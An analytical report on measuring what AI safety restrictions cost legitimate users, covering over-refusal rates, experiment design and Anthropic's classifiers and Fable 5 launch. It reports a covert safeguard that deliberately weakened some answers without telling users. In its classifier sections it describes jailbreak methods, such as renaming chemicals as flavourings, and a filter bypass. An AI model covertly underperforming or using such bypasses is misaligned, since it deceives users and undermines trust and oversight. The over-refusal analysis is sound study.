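# Measuring what AI safety restrictions cost users

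## What a safety restriction can cost a user, and how an experiment measures it

A safety restriction is any limit that a company puts on its AI product to make it harder to use for harm, such as a refusal by the model, a filter around it, a request for approval, or a rule about who gets access. Restrictions also affect people who intend no harm. The user cost is what these people lose compared with what they would have had without the restriction. It is part of what researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system made safe compared with one that is not.

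A developer who knows how much users lose because of a filter can decide whether to keep it, narrow it or spend months building a better one. This loss is hard to measure because a company's records show only what users did with the filter in place, not what the same users would have done without it.

### The main kinds of restriction

The most familiar restriction is the refusal. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. For example, a crime novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the model apologizes and doesn't write the passage.

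A filter is separate from the model. It uses a classifier, a smaller automated system that reads the request or the answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A student revising for a microbiology exam might ask how a toxin works and see only a notice. Text the student didn't type can also trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for some of the company's most capable models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including uploaded files and web search results.

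Some companies soften the block with a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. A gardener who asks Claude Fable 5 about the toxicology of a pesticide may get a reply from Claude Opus 5, and the conversation stays on Opus until the gardener switches back. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI describes its own fallback, which reroutes suspicious traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, and concedes that the system may occasionally flag legitimate work, such as a programmer's test of a website's defences.

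Other restrictions take users' time or effort. OpenAI holds back some answers while an extra check runs. If an account has sent many requests that look risky, the check may run on all of its requests for a while, so a security engineer whose work triggered it could also have to wait for a recipe. An AI agent working on someone's computer may show a permission prompt before it deletes a folder of old photos, and the owner has to stop and read it. Restricted access applies to the person rather than the request. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on signals such as conversation topics and times of use. An adult misclassified as a teenager is moved to ChatGPT for Teens and must give a verification firm a selfie or an identity document to leave it.

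### Five measures of the cost

Suppose a nurse pastes a lab report into Fable 5 and asks what a positive blood culture means for the patient. The biology classifier flags the question, so a weaker model answers it. This scenario is realistic, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that launch and lists interpreting lab results among the everyday uses that an August update was meant to unblock.

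The easiest measure to collect is the trigger rate, the share of requests, sessions or users on which a restriction acts, rightly or wrongly, because it can be calculated from the logs. The August update, for example, cut the trigger rate for biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. The nurse's question and a request for help with a weapon would each count once in that figure. The rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated per request or per user. If a filter stops one request in a thousand at random, someone who sends 500 requests a month has about a 39% chance of being stopped at least once that month. In practice the stops will not be random, and a biology filter will stop a nurse far more often than an accountant.

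Somebody has to read a blocked question to judge whether the block was a mistake. A harmless request that a restriction blocks is a false positive, and the nurse's question is plainly one. Rates of false positives are easy to misread because two different fractions have similar names. One is the share of harmless requests that are blocked, and the other is the share of blocks that are mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 90 of those along with 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, which make up about 92% of all its blocks.

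The definition of a false positive can also change. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. In its August announcement, it counted blocks inside that margin as false positives. Later, in writing about Fable 5.1, it described false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read strictly, that would exclude harmless questions inside the margin, because Anthropic did intend to block them, even though the nurse's experience is the same under both definitions.

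Loss on the task is how much worse or later the nurse's answer was than it would have been without the restriction. To measure it, researchers put the same question to both versions of the product and grade the replies. The weaker model may do just as well on a routine lab value, so that the false positive delays the nurse by a few seconds, but it may do worse on a rare infection with conflicting results. A false positive can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has produced any output, and charges separately for the fallback model's answer.

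A single poor answer may matter less than how the nurse's behaviour changes afterwards. The nurse might ask fewer questions the following week, take clinical questions elsewhere or cancel the subscription. Companies already have plenty of data on engagement, meaning how much people use a product in visits, minutes or days of return. Changes in behaviour can also reveal effects that grading the answers would miss, such as lost trust. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures behaviour over a very short range, by whether a user sends another message after a refusal. Behaviour is an ambiguous sign of loss, though. A nurse who rewords the question three times sends more messages than one who got an answer at once, and a nurse whose hospital pays for only one assistant will keep using it however annoying it becomes.

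Loss of welfare, meaning how much worse off the restriction leaves the person overall, is the most informative measure and the hardest to get. Economists often express it as a payment. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. The median was about $11, and 12% of respondents turned down even $500, so a minority of users accounts for much of the total value.

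Because of that skew, valuing a restriction by its effect on the typical user could be misleading. But the survey's respondents priced the loss of every AI tool at once. In a survey about one biology filter, the nurse would have to price a much smaller loss that is harder to imagine, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that answers to hypothetical offers may be biased even for the larger question. The nurse's price would also leave out any loss to the patient.

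### Why random assignment supplies the comparison

Loss on the task, change in behaviour and loss of welfare each compare two situations, only one of which occurs. Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes, *X*<sub>T</sub> with the restriction and *X*<sub>C</sub> without it. The restriction's effect on that person is *X*<sub>T</sub> − *X*<sub>C</sub>. If the nurse encounters the filter, *X*<sub>C</sub> is the counterfactual, and we cannot learn it from any amount of data about the nurse.

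A developer can still estimate the average difference over many people. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E(*X*<sub>T</sub> − *X*<sub>C</sub>) = E(*X*<sub>T</sub>) − E(*X*<sub>C</sub>), and the developer can estimate the two averages on the right from two separate groups, provided both are fair samples of the same population. An A/B test creates such groups by assigning users at random to two versions of a product. It then compares outcomes in the treatment group, which gets the change, with those in the control group, which doesn't. Nurses, novelists, heavy users and people about to cancel end up in both groups in similar proportions, as do people with traits nobody recorded. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the restriction.

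*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), recommends assigning each user to one group and keeping them there on every visit. If a developer testing a restriction randomly assigned each request instead, the same user could meet the restriction on Monday but not on Tuesday. If that user cancelled on Friday, nobody could tell which version was the cause.

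Two random groups will differ a little by chance, so experimenters report the difference with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would contain the true effect in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. Suppose users with the filter were active 0.02 fewer days a month, with an interval from 0.06 fewer days to 0.02 more. Because the interval includes both zero and a loss three times the estimate, the experiment has neither established a loss nor ruled one out. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many users.

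### The average-effect identity

Most restrictions touch few people, and this shapes everything an A/B test can find. If a restriction changes nothing for the people it never touches, then

average effect = share of users affected × effect on those affected.

Suppose a product has a million users who each have 20 sessions a month, and a filter halves usage for 0.5% of those users. These 5,000 people lose 10 sessions each, or 50,000 of the 20 million total, so average usage falls by 0.25%. A company would approve this filter if it required only that average usage not fall by more than 0.5% (in online experiments, a measure used this way is called a guardrail metric). Yet if usage reflects usefulness, the product is now half as useful to those 5,000 people.

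The same average fall in usage can reflect very different harms. Among a million users, a fall of 0.25% might mean that 5,000 people halved their usage or that everyone dropped one session in 400.

In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) give a rule equivalent to this identity. A 10% improvement in a segment with 1% of users comes to about 0.1% overall, but this is only approximate if the segment differs from the average. If the 5,000 people had been heavy users with 60 sessions a month, halving their usage would have removed 150,000 sessions and lowered the total by about 0.74%, three times as much.

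Measures that are averages for each user cause a less obvious problem. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) gives an example with two people and a feature that saves time. One person meets the feature in one of two sessions and saves 100 milliseconds there, an average of 50 per session. The other meets it in one of ten sessions and saves 20 milliseconds, an average of 2. The true mean across the two people is 26 milliseconds. Multiplying the mean saving where the feature acted (60 milliseconds) by the mean share of sessions in which it acted (30%) gives only 18, because the person who met the feature more often also saved more each time. The same could easily happen with restrictions. If the people who hit a filter most often also lose the most at each block, this calculation would understate the average loss.

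Another assumption is that users whose requests are never blocked lose nothing. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to the Fable models. If such checks noticeably slowed every answer, they would affect every user, regardless of how many requests were blocked.

When a restriction reaches few users, analysts can measure its effect by studying only the people it could have blocked. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, where Deng and Hu worked with features that sometimes appeared in under 0.1% of traffic, teams had to supply this "trigger analysis" for any feature that reached less than 20% of traffic. Comparing blocked users with the whole control group would be worthless, so the system has to log which control users *would* have been blocked, even though no filter acts on them. The analyst can then follow both sets of users from the first block, real or hypothetical. Until then the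 two sets have had the same experience, so any later difference in how often they return can be attributed to the restriction.

### Other study designs, and where each one fails

The main weakness of A/B testing a safety restriction is that some users have to go without it. Kireyev points out that testing a refusal policy means deliberately answering the risky requests it would otherwise stop. The many companies that build products on another firm's model cannot adjust its refusals. An experiment run today also cannot measure what a model's refusals cost users in 2023. A developer can partly avoid the ethical problem by comparing a wide filter with a slightly narrower one, so that the control group gets extra answers only to requests in the safety margin. This measures the cost of the margin but not of the rest of the filter.

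In a shadow deployment, the developer runs a restriction on live traffic and records what it would block, without blocking anything. This works well for measuring the trigger rate on real requests, and reviewers can sample the records for false positives. But because no user experiences a block, the method gives no direct evidence of how blocks affect users' welfare or behaviour, such as whether they reword a question, give up or leave. If the restriction being tested is the only protection, harmful requests also go through during the test.

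A before-and-after comparison measures usage in the weeks before and after a restriction changes. It needs no control group, but other changes in those weeks can also affect usage. For example, there was little time after Anthropic's August update to measure whether health workers came back to Fable 5. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) dates the release of the next version to September 1, less than four weeks after the update. Summer holidays fell in the same weeks.

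A log study uses existing records to compare people who met a restriction with people who did not. It is cheap and can cover years of data, but it is prone to selection effects because the two groups differ from the start. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give an example from Microsoft's Office 365. Subscribers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and are also the least likely to leave. A simple log study of chatbot refusals could go wrong in the same way and find that refusals keep customers loyal. The records also don't show what would have happened if a blocked request had been answered, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Better log studies use accidental variation that resembles random assignment. Kireyev's, for instance, relies on a model sometimes refusing and sometimes answering nearly identical requests.

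Kohavi, Tang and Xu rank randomised experiments above natural experiments and observational studies as evidence of cause and effect, and rank reviews that pool several experiments highest. That ranking seems right for measuring the size of an effect on behaviour. A shadow deployment with careful reviewers may well be better for determining whether a block was a mistake, since an A/B test of usage doesn't involve judging individual requests.

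### The choice of comparison

Even a perfect experiment measures a user's loss relative to whatever the control group received. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores that an independent tester gave Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every blocked question counted as a failure, although the classifiers behaved identically in both cases. The lower score is relevant to a business whose software shows customers an error when a question is blocked, and the higher one to the nurse, whose chat app switches models automatically. Working out how much the classifiers themselves lowered the score would require Fable 5's score without them, which neither figure provides.

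Users may also never have had the option of an unfiltered Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues, "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." Mythos 5 is the version that Anthropic did not release to the public. On this view, a user who drops back to Opus for 5% of requests should compare that with having Opus for all of them. Anthropic makes a related argument for its broad biology filter, saying the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. By that standard, the nurse lost nothing at launch, because the lab question would have gone to Opus either way and Fable 5 was available for everything else.

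This is a fair way to judge the decision to release, but it soon stopped being a good way to judge how broad the filter should be. By August Anthropic had a narrower classifier that, by its own account, still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. From then on it made sense to compare the old filter with the new one, and a lab question sent needlessly to Opus counted as a loss.

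A user whose question is blocked may be able to ask a rival assistant. The users whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had 2.6 different AI products each on average. A nurse with a second assistant open in another tab loses perhaps a minute to a block, while the first company loses a visit and maybe a customer. An experiment inside one product records the lost visit but not the nurse's use of the other assistant, so it can make a small loss to the user look large. If the rival blocks the same question, the nurse loses more, but the first company's usage may fall by less because the nurse has nowhere better to go.

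## Anthropic's jailbreak filters, measured on live traffic

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering questions it would normally refuse. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how often the filters block something in real traffic, but these figures cover only some of the ways the filters can hurt users.

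### How the filters work

Anthropic's researchers start from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the filter should allow and block. The rules allow an explanation of the chemistry of fireworks, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model turns the rules into a large set of invented conversations, and the researchers train classifiers on them. In the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier checks the user's prompt and another scores the answer while the model is still writing it. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops, which could cut off a useful explanation to a chemistry teacher partway through.

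A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as a chemistry teacher's questions. The researchers set up an early prototype to be as hard to break as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every dangerous question in a field, and none of them found one. But the prototype refused too many requests to be sold as a product.

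Better training and new thresholds cut the refusal rate to about 1.74% for a filter with the same constitution. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with a narrower constitution that covers only chemical weapons, and their best-known cost figures come from that version. No paid attackers tried to break it before publication. The evidence for its strength came from automated tests, in which it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%.

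The researchers also chose this filter's thresholds to catch the most jailbreaks while adding no more than half a percentage point to the false positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They set looser limits for two other sets of prompts. The small increase in false positives on ordinary chats was therefore partly a design choice, and the researchers used live traffic to test whether it stayed small with Anthropic's own users.

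### What the 2025 test found

For that test, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and paid users. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the filter, a difference of 19 conversations.

The filter also used 23.7% more computing power. The researchers estimated this from the length of 1,000 sampled exchanges and the prices Anthropic charges outside developers for each size of model. Unlike blocking, the extra computing applies to every request, however harmless. It affects users only if the company passes the expense on, for instance through higher prices or tighter usage limits.

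Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, added that the rise in refusals "was not statistically significant". This means that the 95% confidence interval included zero, which can happen just because the sample is too small. It doesn't show that the filter had no effect on users.

Suppose the model on its own refused 1% of the conversations, or 50 of the 5,000. With the filter, the total would be 69. If an analyst treats these as results from two separate groups of 5,000, the standard error of the difference is

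√(0.01 × 0.99 / 5,000 + 0.0138 × 0.9862 / 5,000) ≈ 0.22 percentage points,

and the 95% interval is 0.38 ± 1.96 × 0.22, or roughly −0.05 to 0.81. Zero is inside the interval, but so is a rise twice as large as the one observed. In a million conversations, the filter might have blocked none or about 8,000. The same thing happens for any starting refusal rate above about 0.8%. The error bars in the paper treat each refusal rate as a separate sample, which probably explains why Anthropic found no significant difference.

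### Why the same conversations give a sharper answer

Separate groups are a poor way to analyse this test. Two random sets of 5,000 conversations will differ in how many requests the model would have refused anyway, and with these numbers that chance variation is large enough to hide 19 extra blocks. When researchers score the same 5,000 conversations with and without the filter, the model's own refusals appear on both sides and cancel out. The filter can block an answer but can't turn a refusal into an answer, so what remains is 19 conversations that changed and 4,981 that didn't. The standard error is then

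√(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000) ≈ 0.087 percentage points,

which gives an interval of about 0.21 to 0.55. This calculation uses only the paper's own figures, since the model's starting refusal rate no longer matters. The interval is well clear of zero. In a million conversations, the filter would block somewhere between 2,100 and 5,500 that the model would have answered.

The narrower interval depends on the assumption that the researchers ran the filter on the same replies they used for the comparison, as they did in a separate test on chemistry chats. If the model instead wrote new replies for the 5,000 conversations, a few would have switched between refusal and answer by chance, and the interval should be somewhat wider.

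The gain in precision has a general formula, which Miller (2024) set out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparisons between language models. If *A* and *B* are the scores of two systems on the same *n* items, the variance of the average difference is

(Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)) / *n*.

Separate groups have no covariance term to subtract from the variance. The more the two systems overlap in which items are hard for them, or here in which conversations they refuse, the larger that term is. In the example with a 1% starting rate, subtracting it cuts the variance to about a sixth, so two separate groups would need around 31,000 conversations each to match the precision of 5,000 scored twice. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calls the improvement "free" and recommends pairing wherever practical.

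Pairing works for refusals because a computer can process a stored conversation both with and without the filter. The same user can't go through a month both ways, so pairing can't measure the filter's effect on subscription cancellations.

### The 2026 version and its shadow deployment

Attackers later found ways around the 2025 design, for example by telling the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A classifier that checked only the answer could not link those names to the chemicals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore checked each answer together with its question. This blocked more attacks but took 50% more computing power.

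They offset that extra computation by checking traffic in stages. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reuses the model's calculations from writing its answer, screens all traffic with almost no added computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block. In 1,736 hours of paid attacks, the team found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

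Anthropic ran the new filter as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 to measure how often it would act. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Sonnet 4.5 already had earlier filters, so Anthropic could test the new one without leaving the model unguarded. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimates that running the filter on traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4.0 would require roughly 1% more computation.

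Anthropic described the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 points. That compares two different things, since the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The filters also cover different weapons and guard different models. Cunningham and colleagues give a more useful comparison, in which all the refusal rates come from production traffic:

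| System | Refusal rate | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks of prompt and answer | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

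On these numbers, the final system refuses about a third less often than the older design, but somewhat more often than the two systems in between. Its main improvements are that it uses less computing power and resists attacks better. The refusal rates were measured in different weeks and, in some cases, on different models, so part of the variation may reflect what people were asking.

### Refusals and false positives

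The 0.38 points and the 0.05% both include everything the filter stopped in a sample of ordinary traffic, and some of those requests may have come from people who really did want help with a weapon. Neither figure is therefore a false positive rate. Neither paper reports that anyone reviewed the blocked conversations to find the mistakes. Yet Anthropic's 2026 post describes both figures as refusals "on harmless queries".

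The 2026 filter would flag 0.05% of all queries, or 500 in every million. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, 0.05% is in practice also the most that the share of harmless queries blocked could be, and reporting it as that share makes the filter look slightly worse than it is. The 0.05% doesn't show what share of blocks are mistakes, since 400 of the 500 flagged queries might be harmless, or only 50.

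Anthropic may have made the same mix-up in another claim. When it released Sonnet 4.5, CyberScoop quoted the company as saying it had cut false positives tenfold since it first described the filters, and by half since it released Claude Opus 4. The refusal rates fell by almost the same factors, tenfold from 0.38 to 0.038 and about half from 0.073 to 0.038. It seems likely that Anthropic counted all refusals as false positives.

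Sharma and colleagues measured false positives on exam questions, which are harmless, so every block is a mistake. The 2025 filter blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test. They also tested 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat. The model alone refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase it caused in general traffic. An AI model had selected these queries by topic, so a few may not have been harmless. Still, the filter was clearly a much bigger problem for chemists than for the average Claude user. The researchers found that larger classifiers produced fewer false positives at the same level of protection, so the burden on chemists may shrink as classifiers improve.

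### What a shadow deployment leaves out

The 2026 shadow deployment blocked nothing, so it gave no evidence of how users react to a block. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that when a live filter blocks a Sonnet 4.5 user, they get an error message and can continue the conversation with the older Sonnet 4. The 0.05% figure would be the same whether a blocked chemistry teacher switched to Sonnet 4 or stopped using Claude.

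Blocking can also change the number of flags. If a student asks five questions about the history of nerve gas and the filter would flag all of them, a shadow deployment records five flags. A live filter might record only one because the student gives up after the first block, or nine because the student tries eight other wordings. So even the trigger rate from a shadow deployment is only an estimate of the live rate. The number of users with at least one flag should be more reliable, because users have the same experience in both cases until the first block.

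### How many users a full A/B test would need

An A/B test could measure how blocks change behaviour, for example by comparing retention, the share of users still active a month later. This is difficult because very few users ever trigger the filter. If someone sends 20 queries a month and each has a one in 2,000 chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag that month is about 1%. Real flags will be concentrated among chemists and biologists, so the true share of users flagged could well be lower, but 1% is a convenient working figure.

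Experimenters usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the number of users this takes in each group as

*n* = 2σ² (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the difference to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as retention, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half the users stay.

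Suppose a block has a severe effect and cuts retention among affected users from 50% to 40%. Since they are 1% of all users, average retention falls by only 0.1 percentage points, so δ is 0.001. Each group then needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.001² = 4 million users.

A much smaller test would probably be misleading. With 100,000 users in each group, the 95% interval would be about ±0.44 percentage points, so the test would most likely show no significant change in retention. Yet about 1,000 people in the filtered group would have encountered a block, and around 100 of them would have left because of it.

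### Comparing only the users the filter would have flagged

Trigger analysis needs far fewer users because it leaves out the 99% the filter never flags, who only add noise. Among flagged users, δ is the full 10 points, so each group needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 400 of them. Since 1% of users are flagged, the company has to enrol about 40,000 users in each group, compared with 4 million without trigger analysis.

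The saving grows as blocks become rarer. If a share *r* of users meets the filter, the number needed in a comparison of everyone rises with 1/*r*², because the average effect shrinks in proportion to *r* and the formula squares it. When the analyst compares only flagged users, enrolment rises with 1/*r*. For the same fall in retention from 50% to 40%:

| Share of users flagged | Users per group, comparing everyone | Users per group, comparing only flagged users |
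|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 4 million | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 400 million | 400,000 |

A filter as broad as the one Fable 5 launched with might be nearer the top row. The numbers also depend heavily on how much a block reduces retention. If a block cut retention from 50% to 48%, each group would need 10,000 flagged users, and therefore a million enrolled users.

An ordinary online experiment doesn't record which control users would have been flagged. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the typical case, in which control users have no access to the new feature and so never trigger it. To identify these users, researchers have to run the filter silently on the unfiltered control group's conversations too, either during the experiment or, as *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) notes, later from stored records.

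Deng and Hu also describe a more sensitive form of trigger analysis that keeps only the sessions in which a feature acted, but it assumes that the feature has no effect on other sessions. It would therefore miss the main worry about a safety filter, which is that an annoyed user won't come back.

The comparison also fails if the filter changes who gets flagged. Schultzberg and Ankargren report in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis* that badly designed rules about whom to include are the most common reason experiments at Spotify end up with lopsided groups. For instance, a slower page can make impatient users leave before they reach the feature under test. Similarly, if the live filter delays every answer and the silent one doesn't, some people in the filtered group may give up before asking the question that would have set it off. A simple check is whether the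 filter flags about the same share of users in both groups.

Some flagged users will also be people the filter is meant to stop, and if they leave, the filter has worked as intended. To measure how the filter affects legitimate users, reviewers would need to read each user's first flagged request, without knowing which group the user was in, and count only users whose request was legitimate. If 80% qualified, the company would need 500 flagged users in each group instead of 400, and about 50,000 enrolled.

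The silent filter gives no protection, so during the test, people in the unfiltered group can get answers to any dangerous requests that the model itself doesn't refuse. This is a security problem as well as an ethical one, because an attacker could open accounts until one landed in the unfiltered group. Testing the old filter against the new one would reduce the danger, but it could take far more users, because only those on whom the two filters disagree would count. If the filters disagreed on one user in a thousand, detecting even a 10-point difference in retention would take 400,000 people in each group.

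## Claude Fable 5 and costs concentrated in a few fields

Anthropic's weapons filter flagged one query in 2,000 in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filters on Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, are much broader. At launch they stopped most questions about biology and much ordinary security work. The published averages don't show how heavily this fell on a few fields.

### Launch, suspension and return

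Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, which only selected organisations may use. In its launch announcement, Anthropic named three subjects on which classifiers would keep Fable 5 from answering: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice about the switch. In Anthropic's early data, this switch happened in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic executive Dianne Penn called the approach "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

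Users soon found harmless questions that set off the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after launch, though the same question later got a normal answer. In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter set off the filters by asking how misinformation about cancer spreads online. Claburn's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026) collects similar complaints from customers. These were plainly mistakes, but people tend to post the silliest examples, so the complaints don't measure how often mistakes happened.

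Anthropic had also hidden a fourth safeguard from users. If someone asked for help building frontier language models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without notifying them. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations", according to the original system card (its report on the model's safety tests), which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in a blog post on June 10. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers were furious. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus as well.

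On June 12 the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new cyber classifier it trained before the model came back on July 1. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement with the government a "fragile truce".

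### Why Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmless

Many of these blocks were deliberate. After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish. "Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
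| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The blocked part of the lower two rows is the safety margin. A classifier can't separate the rows cleanly, because a programmer fixing a login page may write nearly the same request as someone planning to break into it. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

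Suppose a company receives 100,000 security-related requests, of which 100 are dangerous. With a small margin, its filter blocks 95 dangerous requests and 2,000 harmless ones. With a large margin, it blocks 99 and 10,000. The larger margin therefore blocks 2,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one. That could be worthwhile if one of the four additional dangerous requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it might not be if the fallback model would have helped the attacker just as much.

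The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the filter also blocks plenty of harmless behaviour, there is a fair chance that the unlocked behaviour is of little use to the attacker. Anthropic said Amazon's discovery was of this kind. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but its argument is fairly strong, since an attacker could have used one of those models instead.

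If Opus 4.8 can find a vulnerability as well as Fable 5 can, a defender whose request goes to Opus may lose very little on that request. The defender could lose more later, because the conversation stays on Opus even after they move on to a harder problem. Switching back to Fable 5 may set off the filter again, because Anthropic checks the whole conversation, including the original request. The help page suggests editing the earlier message before switching back.

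### Requests, sessions, users and fields

The figure of under 5% counts sessions. It would look very different if Anthropic had counted something else. Suppose every user has 20 sessions a month with 20 requests in each, and 5% of sessions contain one blocked request at a random point, after which Opus answers for the rest of the session. The same filter then produces all of these rates:

| What the company counts | Rate |
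|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 0.25% |
| Answers that come from the weaker model | about 2.6% |
| Sessions with a block | 5% |
| Users with a block that month, if blocks fall at random | about 64% |
| Users with a block that month, if all blocks fall on one user in ten | 10% |

In the last row, the affected users encounter a block in half of their sessions. A company could truthfully publish either the 0.25% or the 64%, and the two figures would give readers opposite impressions.

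None of these rates separates users by field. Suppose biologists are 2% of users and meet a block in 90% of their sessions, while everyone else meets one in 3%. The average is 4.7%, which is still "under 5%". Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* raises this objection to Anthropic's figure and argues that the affected users may include the most advanced ones, such as security researchers and chip designers. It offers no data on who was affected, but because the filters target specialist subjects, the blocks are almost certainly concentrated in some fields.

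Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, nearly all of it from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affected about 30% of it. If they sent ten times the average, it affected about 3%. In either case, an AI laboratory would have been affected far more than the overall figure of 0.03% suggests.

Another published rate for Anthropic's filters, 0.05%, comes from the Sonnet 4.5 shadow deployment, half a year before Fable 5 came out, and it counts queries, not sessions. In the example above, Fable 5's filters act on 0.25% of requests, which is five times that rate. Comparing 0.05% of queries with 5% of sessions would make them seem to act 100 times as often.

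### A restriction that users cannot see

The blogger mkotlikov pointed out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the 0.03% is how often the hidden safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. The secrecy would have made those mistakes hard to find. A researcher who gets a weakened answer may blame the prompt, the data or a hard problem. Users don't complain about a block they don't know about, so a developer relying on complaints to measure false positives would find almost none.

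An A/B test could have measured the hidden safeguard's effect even if users never suspected it was there. Anthropic could have randomly assigned some AI developers to a version without the safeguard, then compared how well their code worked with the code of developers who had it. Only Anthropic could have run this test, though, and outside researchers benchmarking the model would have had no way to tell which answers were weakened.

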